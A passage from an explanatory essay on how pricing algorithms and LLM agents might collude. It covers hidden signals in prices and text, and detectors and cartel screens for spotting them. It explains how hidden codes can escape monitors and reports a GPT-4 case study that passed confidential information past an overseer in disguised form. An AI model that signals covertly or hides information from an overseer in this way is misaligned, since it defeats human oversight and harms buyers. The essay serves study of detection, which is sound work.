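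This pattern suggests that the gain came from weaker competition, because software that merely predicted costs or demand better would also help a station with no competitor. The gain could still come from correlated mistakes, like those of the mistaken twins in the first section, which also require two sellers with software. Unlike the twins, though, the German stations reacted to each other. After both stations in a market had adopted the software, each was 18 percentage points more likely to answer the other's price cut with its own within five minutes. Part of this increase follows from the method, because a faster response to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters. But the method doesn't explain why the stations became more likely to follow price cuts and no more likely to follow price rises.

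### The year before margins rose

In the draft, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations adopted, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the 3.9-cent figure is clearly different from zero. Because the data end in December 2018, that figure comes from a fairly short period in the markets that adopted earliest.

The delay matters because the possible explanations imply different timing. Better forecasts or faster responses should raise margins as soon as a station switches the software on. Software that is bad at competing should charge too much at first and perhaps improve later. A slow rise in margins suggests that people or software were learning.

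The software probably did not learn the way the Q-learning programs did. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes in a year, while the programs of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 rounds. Frick (2026) raises this mismatch in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* and tests a more modern learning method in the same two-seller market. This method applies what it learns from one price to nearby prices, instead of updating a single cell in a table. High prices could emerge within 50,000 rounds, which is still almost six years at one round per hour. In 36% of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-round undercut unprofitable.

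Commercial programs may need less time in the market because, as Clark and Ershov explain, they are first trained on past prices, sales and costs. But those records mostly come from a time when people set the rival's prices, so they contain little about how another program would respond. Station owners may also have done some of the learning. For example, they may have noticed that price cuts no longer brought in customers and adjusted the software's goals. Software companies say that most owners leave the programs alone, but nobody outside those companies can check this.

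Human cartels can also raise prices slowly. The draft cites work showing that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, whose members had explicit agreements, took several years to do so. The delay suggests learning rather than an immediate mechanical effect, but we can't tell from it whether people or programs learned.

### How people learned to coordinate in Perth

The best-documented case of sellers learning to coordinate through prices involves people. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studies petrol stations in Perth, Australia, where prices moved in cycles of a large jump followed by days of small cuts. Starting a jump is risky because a station that raises its price alone loses customers until the others follow.

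Local rules made it riskier for a station to raise its price alone. Each station had to report the next day's price to a government website, FuelWatch, by early afternoon, and then keep that price for 24 hours. It had to choose before seeing its rivals' prices for the next day, and if none of them matched a price jump, it couldn't reverse the jump until the 24 hours were over.

Over about three years, the largest firms solved this problem without needing to exchange messages. BP led with price experiments that established two focal points, which were to raise prices on Thursdays and to cut them by two cents a litre per day between increases. Firms then knew when to raise prices, and the fixed daily cut limited how hard they competed between increases and made larger cuts easy to spot. Margins rose as the other big firms adopted the pattern.

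Byrne and de Roos could follow this because they had 15 years of daily prices for every station in the city, with the change in the middle. The years before the change showed what ordinary competition in Perth looked like, and the station-level prices showed which firm moved first and which followed. A citywide average price would have shown higher margins and regular jumps, but not the experiments that led to them. Even so, price records can't rule out a private agreement that left no trace in them.

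The German study had similarly detailed price data, but it had to infer when each station adopted pricing software. The Perth study examined the change in pricing behaviour itself, so the researchers didn't need to know what tools the firms used.

### When one seller reacts faster

Software can also raise prices without anyone learning to coordinate. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, frequently collected allergy medicine prices from five large online retailers. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The fast retailers reacted quickly when a slower one changed its price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

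The two-seller market from the first section shows how a difference in how quickly sellers change prices can raise both their prices. Suppose one seller sets its price on Sunday for the whole week, and the other uses software that responds within the hour with whatever price earns that seller the most. The slow seller is in the same position as the patient LLM agent with a short-sighted rival in the previous section. The slow seller does best by charging 1.64, and the software responds with about 1.545. The slow seller's profit rises from 0.223 to 0.237, and the fast seller's rises to 0.295.

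Both sellers gain and customers pay more, even though neither seller rewards or punishes the other. The fast seller undercuts because that is immediately profitable, and the slow seller takes this into account when setting its price. In the example, as in the retail data, the slower seller charges more.

If both sellers use software that follows the other's price, the effect can be much larger. Let $b$ be the part of a price change that the rival's software copies, so that with $b = 0.5$ a cut of 10 cents leads the rival to cut by 5. If both sellers use such rules, the balance between margin and lost customers becomes

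$$p - 1 = \frac{0.25}{1-(1+b)\,q}$$

With $b = 0$ this is the competitive condition from the first section, and with $b = 1$ it is the monopoly condition. If a seller's rival copies half of each price change, the sellers can sustain a price of about 1.71. Full copying supports 1.925, because a seller then cannot undercut its rival by cutting its price. Brown and MacKay show more generally that simple linear rules can support even fully collusive prices without a scheme of cooperation and punishment.

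Petrol stations provide an example that doesn't depend on software. In 2015, Shell promised German loyalty-card holders that it would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. According to the draft by Assad and colleagues, two studies found that this guarantee quickly raised average prices. (Their own data start in 2016, and leaving out Shell stations didn't change their main results.)

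The higher prices at the slow online retailers are weaker evidence, because retailers also differ in their costs and customers. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the data and compared it with a hypothetical market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. They estimated that the retailers' technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. Nobody has observed the hypothetical market, so the accuracy of these estimates depends on the model.

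This mechanism could also explain the German results. Two stations that each follow the other's price cuts within minutes would have little reason to undercut, even if neither had learned to punish. Unequal speed can't explain the results, since margins didn't rise when only one station adopted the software, and the draft found no change at the station without it. The main evidence against rapid following by both stations is that margins rose only after a delay. This isn't conclusive, because owners may have needed time to discover that price cuts were no longer profitable.

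### Repricing rules on Amazon

Many sellers on online marketplaces use repricers, programs that apply a rule chosen by the seller, whether or not the rule is sensible. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million. The sellers were clearly reacting to each other, but neither gained anything from it.

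A rule that always undercuts the cheapest rival would drive prices down to the lowest level its owner allows. Musolff (2022) found that some Amazon sellers avoid this with better-designed rules that regularly reset the price to a high level, typically at night. Lee describes the repricing patterns Musolff found as consistent with tacit collusion.

Suppose two sellers use rules that undercut each other by 10 cents, down to a minimum of $12. Both prices soon reach $12 and stay there unless one seller raises its price. If one resets to $20 every night, the other's rule raises its price to $19.90, and the undercutting starts again. If prices take all day to fall back to $12, they average about $16. If the other seller doesn't follow the increase, the reset costs little because few customers shop at that hour.

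This is tacit coordination, because the reset is profitable only if the other seller's pricing rule follows it. It is unusually easy to see in price data, since the price rises at a regular time when neither costs nor demand would explain the increase. Two sellers who each reset on their own schedule could produce the same sawtooth pattern, so an investigator would want to check whether one seller's reset leads the other to raise its price.

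### One supplier for many landlords

In all these markets, sellers can react to each other's public prices. Landlords who use the same rent-setting software may instead be connected through that software. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites research by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) that associates common pricing software, including products from the company RealPage, with higher rents in US apartment markets during economic recoveries.

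Software that tracks demand more closely would raise rents sooner when demand picks up, even if every landlord used a different program, so higher rents in a recovery don't establish that landlords coordinated. An earlier version of the study by Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with the software also lowered rents more in downturns, as this explanation predicts. It also found higher rents where more buildings used the software, including at buildings without it. Better forecasting by individual landlords doesn't easily explain that finding, but weaker competition would, because a landlord without the software can charge more when its competitors do.

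A shared supplier of price recommendations can raise prices even if its clients never look at one another. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market follow recommendations from one company. If the company finds each client's best price taking the other's price as given, it recommends 1.473. If it maximises the clients' combined profit, it recommends 1.925. The clients behave identically in both cases, and only what the company's software maximises differs. In the terms of the first section, the shared recommendations are a common cause, but they can have the same effect on prices as an agreement. Economists call this arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion, and plaintiffs allege it in lawsuits against RealPage.

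An agent's response to a rival's price cut is informative when agents are independent, but less so when sellers share a supplier, because a client might not respond until the next recommendation arrives. More useful evidence would be the supplier's code, the private data it collects from each client, and how often clients accept its recommendations. Acceptance matters because each client could still earn more by undercutting the recommended price, 22% more in the two-seller example.

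The German study can't separate these cases, because the researchers couldn't see which software each station used. Two stations in the same postcode may have bought the same product. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software at petrol stations.

### Still no field data on language models

There is no known field study of LLM agents setting prices against one another. The field studies Lee listed in October 2026 all concern older software. Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that agents built on language models were only beginning to interact across organisations, which may be why there is so little to study.

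Firms also may not keep using software that raises prices in experiments. In the laboratory study *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), many human participants chose to let an algorithm set their prices, but fewer did so as they gained experience. When participants handed over the decision completely, prices were higher at first but fell in later games. Experiments that assign an agent to every seller leave out the choice of whether to use one.

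The German method may be harder to apply to LLM agents. It detects pricing software by changes in how often and how quickly a seller reprices, and a shop that replaces an ordinary repricer with an LLM agent might keep the same schedule. A marketplace that supplies the agents itself, as Alibaba's Xianyu does, should know which sellers switched them on and when. With those dates and the sellers' prices, researchers could compare markets with no, one and several LLM agents.

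## Signals hidden in ordinary outputs and prices

A bid or a price can carry a message in digits that hardly affect what anyone pays. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) found such messages in an auction of radio licences that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held from August 1996 to January 1997. The FCC sold 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets. Companies bid whole-dollar amounts in rounds, and after each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name.

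US West and McLeod kept outbidding each other for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, US West also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa. McLeod had held the highest bid in Waterloo, $287,000, since round 24, and had to offer $345,000 to get the licence back. The last three digits of US West's bid were the number for Rochester, the market it wanted McLeod to leave. McLeod bid for Rochester once more, US West bid $62,378 on another of McLeod's licences, and McLeod then stopped bidding for Rochester.

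To find similar cases, Cramton and Schwartz ran a program over all 23,157 bids. It searched mainly for a motive to retaliate. It flagged bids where the bidder had shown no recent interest in that market, had just lost the lead on another licence to the company it was now displacing, and was still competing for that other licence. The program found 559 such bids after round 40. Cramton and Schwartz checked them by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 of which used market numbers.

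A bid's final digits alone would have been a poor guide to whether the bidder was referring to a market. For example, 1,551 bids ended in 1, most likely because bidders wanted to beat a rival by a dollar rather than to refer to market 1 (Aberdeen, South Dakota). One company, NorthCoast, ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature.

The digits also don't seem to have made retaliation work better. It succeeded in 12 of the 23 bouts with market numbers and in 7 of the 14 without. The true success rate without numbers may be higher, because Cramton and Schwartz excluded some bids without numbers that worked at once, since these could have been coincidences. Unlike the digits, which serve only to inform, the retaliating bid itself costs the rival money, and the rival can work out why even without digits. Such a bid is much like the price cuts Calvano's programs made when a rival undercut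 them.

Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two groups of licences open to all bidders, the six paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. The six still paid less after Cramton and Schwartz allowed for differences between markets. However, the licences they won straight after a successful signal weren't noticeably cheaper, perhaps because companies signalled where competition was fiercest. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial and make no claim about what the bidders intended.

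### How much a few digits can say

Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two free digits in a bid can take 100 values, so they can carry up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Three free digits can carry almost 10 bits, which is enough to identify one of 493 markets, since that takes just under 9.

These figures assume that every ending would look equally normal. Suppose a shop normally ends 70% of its prices in 99, 20% in 95 and 10% in 00. A sender who must keep to those proportions can convey at most about 1.2 bits per price. A platform can also limit which amounts participants can choose. The FCC later replaced free-form bids with a menu of nine increments, which can convey at most 3.2 bits per bid, too few to identify a market in a single bid.

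But collusion may not need many bits. One is enough to tell a partner whether to hold its price or cut it.

### How much a signal shows

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a choice between two explanations of what an observer sees. Either the messages are ordinary, or they contain something hidden. How hard it is to choose depends on how much the two kinds of message differ, which Cachin measures by their divergence (relative entropy):

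$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\,\ln\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

Here $P_C(x)$ is the probability of message $x$ in ordinary communication, and $P_S(x)$ is its probability when messages carry a signal. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical, and an observer who has only the messages cannot tell the two kinds apart, even with unlimited computing power.

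A divergence of 0.01 nats per message is small but not negligible. For example, if half of a shop's prices normally end in an even digit, a signal that raised this share to 57% would have a divergence of about 0.01 nats.

Let α be the chance that a detector raises a false alarm and β the chance that it misses a real signal. For $n$ independent messages, Cachin's result implies

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\leq\; nD$$

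For a detector that never raises a false alarm, α is 0 and the left side becomes ln(1/β). If the detector may miss at most 5% of cases, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) = ln 20, or about 3.0. With D = 0.01, it needs at least 3.0/0.01, or about 300 messages. A shop that changes a price ten times a day would produce that many in a month.

The best case for the detector is when about one signal-bearing message in a hundred contains something that ordinary messages never contain. The chance of seeing no such message among 300 signal-bearing messages is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In the example with even digits, ordinary prices have both even and odd endings, so a detector that must never raise a false alarm can never flag anything. If it is allowed a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, it needs about 550 prices.

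### What counts as ordinary

All of this requires the observer to know what ordinary messages look like. The observer needs enough records from agents in similar circumstances that weren't signalling to distinguish 57% from 50%. In the contest over Rochester, ordinary bids were easy to recognize because the companies' other bids ended in three zeros.

Language models have no such baseline. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting harmless examples of a model's written reasoning is circular, because one must first know which examples contain hidden content. What is normal also varies between models and training methods. For example, OpenAI's o3 sometimes used strange wording in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether this was a harmless by-product of training or an attempt to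 encode something. A detector tuned to one version of a model might therefore raise an alarm after an ordinary update.

### Sharing a code without contact

A signal is useful only if the receiver knows the code. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) explains that both sides must settle on a set of possible messages and ways to encode and decode them.

According to the essay *Secret Collusion*, a known algorithm can hide a message in a language model's output without changing the output's statistics at all. This perfect secrecy requires the sender and receiver to already share a secret random key. Agents that have never been in contact don't normally have one, so they would probably have to use a more detectable method.

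**Common defaults.** Copies of a model may choose the same obvious code without communicating. When Motwani and colleagues asked copies of GPT-4 to choose a code without consulting each other, the copies agreed on a simple one about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16% of the time. But an overseer with access to the same model can ask it which code it would choose.

If a model learns a code during training, every copy has it from the start. Anwar and colleagues produced such codes deliberately, by rewarding models for using codewords to track a series of coin flips. Companies that license the same model would share the code, even if none of them knew about it.

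Agents may also develop a code through feedback, if using it earns them more reward. Motwani and colleagues consider agents that gain by colluding and are penalised only if an overseer catches them. The most rewarding behaviour is to collude out of sight, so penalising visible collusion can encourage hidden collusion, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden signalling can emerge between models that nobody prompted to use it. Both agents must be able to learn in some way, so this seems most likely when one developer trains them together. If two shops' agents run on fixed models, the agents can learn only from their notes and recent history.

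### What language models have managed

Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the skills needed for hidden signalling. GPT-4 was clearly the best, but its agents got a hidden message past an overseer in only about 26% of attempts. GPT-4 also failed at the encryption that more secure methods require.

In a case study, Motwani's team gave GPT-4 confidential information about companies, told it not to share the information, and mentioned that an overseer was watching. GPT-4 at first refused to give a user advice based on the information. The researchers then gave it background knowledge that the user also had but, as far as GPT-4 knew, the overseer did not, and it passed on the information in disguised form. The team concluded that monitoring and standard security measures were probably enough for the models of the time, but that models' ability to hide information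 was improving quickly. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its success rates are mainly of historical interest.

Anwar and colleagues still described current models' abilities as "nascent" in 2026, and therefore taught models codes in order to study detection. They compare two readers of the same text. The receiver may know a code, while the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Each attempts a task with and without the text, and the improvement shows how much usable information the text gave it. The normalised steganographic gap is

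$$1-\frac{I_{\text{sentinel}}}{I_{\text{receiver}}}$$

where each $I$ is that reader's improvement. In the coin-flip task, the text raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that knew half of the codewords improved by 37 points, which gives a gap of 0.29. With a sentinel that knew none of them, the gap was 0.92.

The gap depends on the sentinel as well as the code. In another version of the task, sentinels with more time to reason worked out more of the codewords, and the gap shrank. The gap also depends on the task, because a text can hide one fact from the sentinel while revealing another. An overseer therefore needs some idea of what agents might want to conceal.

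Another experiment shows the difference between a hidden signal and one that merely avoids certain words. Anwar's team trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone according to the applicant's nationality, without mentioning nationality. The model then used its own summary to decide on the loan. The gap was never positive, because any attentive reader could pick up the tone, although a filter that searched for nationalities would have missed it.

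### Comparing the partner with an outsider

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, looks at how agents act on a message instead of what they can decode from it. If the wording contains a code, rewording the message without changing its meaning should affect the partner's behaviour but not an outsider's. An equivalent test in the spectrum auction would have been to show McLeod a bid of $313,000 instead of $313,378 and see whether it reacted differently.

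Denamganaï tested a hidden signal in a simulated market where three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek's v4-flash model, traded for ten hours. In some markets, the first letter of one seller's remarks was a code for whether a second seller should hold or lower its price. A script supplied the remarks, so the mix of messages was the same in the market with only the code and the market with only a shared bonus.

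The test works on logged runs:

1. Take the prompt that the partner received, and have a language model reword the remark in it.
2. Run the partner several times on each version, and record how often it lowers, holds or raises its price, or withdraws.
3. Measure how far these proportions shift. If the partner held its price in 90% of runs with the original and 30% with the new wording, and lowered it in the rest, the shift is 0.6.
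4. Repeat this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model in the partner's position but without its private instructions and notes.
5. Subtract the outsider's shift from the partner's, after correcting both for random variation.

For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

| Market | Partner's shift minus outsider's | 95% interval | Markets flagged from all sellers' messages |
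|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral remarks | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated plans | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, stated plans agree with it | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 (same markets as next row) |
| Code, stated plans contradict it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 9 of 10 (same markets as previous row) |

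The test separated the markets with a code from those without one, but Claude did not. When it read only the signalling seller's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read everyone's, it flagged nearly all of them, including nine of the ten where the experimenters hadn't set up any collusion. It flagged those nine because the sellers talked openly about minimum prices. An overseer might well want to know about that, so these alarms are false only in the sense that the collusion wasn't part of the experiment's design.

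Denamganaï's results show that the test can detect a code that a partner follows. They don't show how often agents would invent one, because the experimenters wrote the code and neither seller tried to evade the test. The outsider also runs on the same model as the partner, so if the code came from training or a common default, the outsider might follow it too and the difference between them would shrink. The test is therefore weakest for the codes that agents could most easily share without contact. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from a different provider, and a result from Anwar and colleagues supports this. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 seemed to decode part of a code that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 used, while those based on the newer GPT-5 decoded less.

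### A detector that sees only outward behaviour

Denamganaï's test requires someone who can rerun the agents. On a marketplace where many companies run their own agents, no one can rerun them all or read their internal states. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for this situation. It uses the agents' messages, their tool calls (requests to other software) and the timing of both, and it may see only some of the agents. It combines five kinds of evidence:

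- **Dependence on outcomes.** Across repeated runs, the detector estimates how much an agent's output reveals about a result that colluders would care about, such as which supplier wins a contract. The measure is mutual information, which is zero if the two are unrelated.
- **Shuffled identities.** The detector calculates a statistic from the real pairing of agents and outcomes, then recalculates it many times with the agents' names shuffled. If the real value is 0.30 and the shuffled values average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the score is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.05 = 4.
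- **Wording.** It compares the frequencies of words and phrases with those in ordinary messages.
- **Timing.** It looks for regular patterns in the gaps between messages and in the rate of actions.
- **Tool calls.** It measures how varied the order and content of the calls are.

A trained classifier combines these signals into one score. To set the alarm threshold, Ghanem runs groups of agents known not to collude and picks the score that only 1% or 0.1% of those runs exceed. The 0.1% threshold needs at least 999 control runs, because with fewer, even the highest score isn't rare enough.

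Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high when collusion is rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 groups of agents, and ten of the groups are colluding. A rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms alongside at most ten real cases, and a rate of 0.1% still produces about ten false alarms.

Nobody yet knows how many real cases the detector would catch, or how well it would perform against agents that adapt. Ghanem labels all the figures in the results tables as illustrative placeholders, to be replaced by measurements. In the planned test of adaptation, an adversary that knows the detector's design, but not the control runs, revises its code for up to eight rounds. It keeps a revision only if the change lowers the detector's score and still gets enough information through. Ghanem intends to report accuracy after each round, which would be more informative than one score against a fixed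 code.

What the paper does establish is a limit on any detector of this kind, which follows from Cachin's measure. If ε is the total divergence in everything the detector sees, and α its false-alarm rate, the share of real cases it catches is at most

$$\alpha+\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

At 0.01 nats per message, ten messages give an ε of 0.1, so the detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 22 percentage points. With 100 messages the limit is 71 points, and at 200 it reaches 100 points, so the formula no longer constrains the detector. If the detector sees only a quarter of the messages, the limit given by the formula is halved.

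Ghanem concludes that agents can always signal slowly enough to escape notice, which is true for a record of fixed length. But if each message leaves even a slight trace, the traces add up as the record grows, provided the observer can tell that the messages come from the same agents. Stable agent identities are therefore valuable, and Ghanem suggests using them to link records from separate sessions.

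Common causes are a problem here too. Shuffling identities works only if innocent agents are interchangeable, and real suppliers aren't. The supplier with the lowest costs wins more often and may also word its bids differently, so wording can correlate with outcomes even when no agent is signaling. Control runs can correct for this only if they reproduce the differences between suppliers, and competing companies may not supply the information needed to do that.

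Codes that depend on what agents choose to say, rather than how they word it, are the hardest to find. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes work by Guo and colleagues in which agents coordinated through statements that were each true and harmless on their own. Denamganaï's test can't detect such codes because rewording a message preserves its meaning. Motwani and colleagues prove that rewriting every message before delivery doesn't remove them either. The dependence between outputs and outcomes is the most likely of Ghanem's five kinds of evidence to reveal them, but measuring it requires many repeated runs.

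## Testing recorded behaviour for coordination

Several of the tests for hidden signals require running the agents again, which an investigator who has only records of prices or bids can't do. Competition authorities have long faced this problem with human cartels. One of their tools is the screen, a statistical test that picks out markets worth investigating.

Harrington's *Detecting Cartels* (2004) distinguishes screening from verification (trying to rule out competition as an explanation) and prosecution. Harrington advises against screening for high profit margins, because patents, distinctive products and customers who don't shop around also produce them, probably far more often than collusion does. Most screens therefore examine how prices behave rather than how high they are.

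### Steady prices and weak responses to cost

One well-known screen looks for unusually steady prices. It computes the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the price divided by the average price. Collusion should lower this number because cartel members must coordinate each price change, and because sharp changes might make buyers suspicious.

*A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) studied a cartel that sold frozen perch to the US military. After the cartel collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the price's coefficient of variation rose from 0.022 to 0.095. The cost of fresh perch also became more variable, but by much less. Evidence from other cartels is mixed. Harrington cites a study that found steadier prices under collusion for lysine, a feed additive, but less steady prices for citric acid.

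Abrantes-Metz and colleagues searched 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, for clusters with high, steady prices and found none. They point out that the stations may have been competing, or that the search may have missed collusion.

Programs can change prices together without a meeting, which weakens the reasons for expecting coordinated prices to be steady. In about a third of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, the programs settled into a repeating cycle. The screen would also fail on the nightly resets on Amazon. If two sellers undercut each other down to $12 and stay there, their prices have a coefficient of variation of 0. If a reset to $20 each night starts a steady fall to $12, the coefficient is about 0.14, so the screen would wrongly flag the first pair instead of the second.

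A related screen measures how much of a cost change reaches the price. Harrington and Imhof, in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, give the example of a urethane cartel whose prices barely moved while input costs swung widely. The two-seller market from the first section shows the same tendency. If the unit cost rises from 1 to 1.20, competing sellers raise their price from 1.473 to 1.651, passing on 89% of the increase. Sellers at the monopoly price go from 1.925 to 1.984, passing on only 29%. (Other demand curves give different figures.)

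A program's prices may not respond to costs simply because its only inputs are past prices, as with the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues. Once such a program stops learning, a cost increase doesn't change its price, whether that price is competitive or collusive.

### Sudden breaks

Collusion has to change how firms set prices, so its beginning or end may show up as a structural break. The German petrol study used such breaks to infer which stations had adopted software, but a cartel screen tests for breaks that costs and demand don't explain.

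Some signs of coordination are visible in a simple plot. Harrington and Imhof describe Mexican tenders for generic drugs in which prices were high and steady until the cartel ended, then suddenly became lower and more variable. In 139 Japanese tenders for road paving, the winning bid was either 91–95% of the maximum the buyer allowed or exactly the minimum, because a cartel occasionally broke down or faced outsiders.

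Price wars can also produce breaks. A cartel of American railroads in the late nineteenth century switched between high prices and price wars, which cut prices by about 40%. Harrington reports that Porter estimated six to eleven such switches after accounting for demand and changes in the cartel's membership.

Algorithms could coordinate without a visible break in the price data. In Germany, margins rose only about a year after petrol stations adopted pricing software, and a slow rise is harder to date. Most punishments by Calvano's programs would last about half an hour if sellers changed prices every five minutes, so daily price records would miss them. There is also no punishment to record if no seller ever undercuts the others.

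Software updates can also cause sudden breaks in pricing. If a provider releases a new model and several sellers switch to it the same day, their prices may all change at once even if no seller is responding to the others. Release dates would help an investigator identify which sellers share a model, but a break on a release date is poor evidence that they coordinate.

### Patterns among losing bids

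In a rigged auction, the cartel chooses a winner beforehand and the other members submit cover bids, which are meant to lose. Cover bids must be safely above the winning bid, but otherwise their size hardly matters. In a Swiss example from Harrington and Imhof, the two lowest bids were 36,800 francs apart, while neighbouring losing bids were only 3,561 to 6,141 francs apart. To compare tenders of different sizes, the screen divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids, which gives 4.97 in this example.

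Across thousands of auctions, the same practice results in a shortage of nearly tied bids. In one large set of government tenders, losing bids most often exceeded the lowest bid by about 2% of the maximum allowed bid, but very few bids were almost tied. This is hard to reconcile with competition, because a winner who expected such a gap could have asked for slightly more and still won.

The Swiss competition authority uses machine learning to combine many such statistics. Its economists compute them for tenders already known to be collusive or competitive, train a program on three quarters of the tenders, and test it on the rest. Huber and Imhof classified 84% of tenders correctly in a sample of 584. Bids from firms outside the cartel make detection harder because they obscure the pattern. When researchers added five simulated competitive bids to each collusive tender, accuracy was 76%. It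 rose to 86% when they calculated the statistics for every possible group of three or four bidders, since some groups contain only cartel members.

A program trained in one market may not work in another. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) finds that bid rigging moves the statistics in the same direction in 12 of 13 markets, but the statistics' normal levels and the size of the effect vary between markets, even within the same country.

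These patterns depend on someone having chosen the winner in advance. The GPT-4 agents in the auctions of Fish and colleagues were each trying to win, so they had no reason to submit cover bids, which are meant to lose, and shops that post prices don't bid. A screen trained on human cartels could therefore miss coordination among such agents. Retraining it would require labelled examples of coordinating agents, which so far come almost entirely from laboratory markets.

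### Whether sellers' prices depend on each other

A more general approach is to test whether one agent's behaviour carries information about another's. The simplest measure is correlation, which is 1 if two agents' prices move together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Suppose two sellers each set their price at cost plus a fixed margin, with some random variation. The cost has a standard deviation of 2, and each seller's own variation has a standard deviation of 1, so each price has a variance of 2² + 1² = 5. The sellers share only the cost, so the covariance of their prices is 4 and the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. Subtracting the cost from both prices leaves only the independent variation, and the correlation drops to 0.

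This works only if the observer knows the cost accurately. Suppose the observer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best correction still leaves a cost variance of 4 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8 in both prices, and the correlation between them falls only to 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 0.44. So even with a fairly good cost estimate, two sellers that ignore each other would look strongly connected.

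Bajari and Ye, whose work Harrington describes, applied this test to 138 highway maintenance contracts in the American Midwest. They predicted each firm's bid from its distance to the site, its spare capacity and similar factors, then checked whether the unexplained parts of two firms' bids were correlated. Four of 23 pairs failed at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. Three of those pairs rarely bid against each other, which left one suspicious pair, whose firms had both been involved in bid rigging in the late 1980s.

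However, when Bajari and Ye compared full models of competition and collusion, they found that competition was almost certain, partly because the collusive models implied implausibly large markups on some contracts. They also warned that two firms using the same subcontractor would fail the correlation test even if they were not colluding.

The test can also miss real coordination. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) examines a cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino that met weekly from 1999 to 2005. The cartel tended to give contracts to firms that were near the site and had little other work, which would probably have won under competition anyway. The bids followed costs so closely that tests of this kind often missed the cartel, although it raised prices by at least 45%. The spacing of the bids was more revealing, since the 76% and 86% accuracy figures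 come from this cartel's tenders.

**Granger causality** also takes the order of events into account. The observer predicts seller B's price from B's own past prices, then adds seller A's past prices. If the prediction improves by more than chance would explain, A "Granger-causes" B. Despite the name, this doesn't prove that A influences B, because a common cause can produce the same result. If both sellers base their prices on the same cost, but A updates on Monday and B on Tuesday, A's price will help predict B's.

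Competing sellers also respond to each other. In the two-seller market, a seller that cares only about the current round lowers its price by about 0.04 when its rival cuts by 0.10. The GPT-4 agents studied by Fish and colleagues reacted much less but charged higher prices, so a stronger reaction is not stronger evidence of collusion.

**Mutual information**, the measure in Ghanem's detector of how much one thing reveals about another, also picks up relationships that aren't linear. In bits, it is

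$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose A's price rises, stays the same or falls with equal chance each day, and B runs a promotion whenever A's price changes. The correlation between A's price change and B's promotion is 0, even though A's price change determines whether B runs a promotion. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits. But a common cause can also produce mutual information. In the cost example, if the variation follows a normal distribution, the prices share 0.74 bits, all of it due to the cost.

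**Transfer entropy** combines the two ideas. It measures how much A's last move tells the observer about B's next move, beyond what B's own last move already does:

$$T_{A\to B}=I(A_{t-1};B_t\mid B_{t-1})$$

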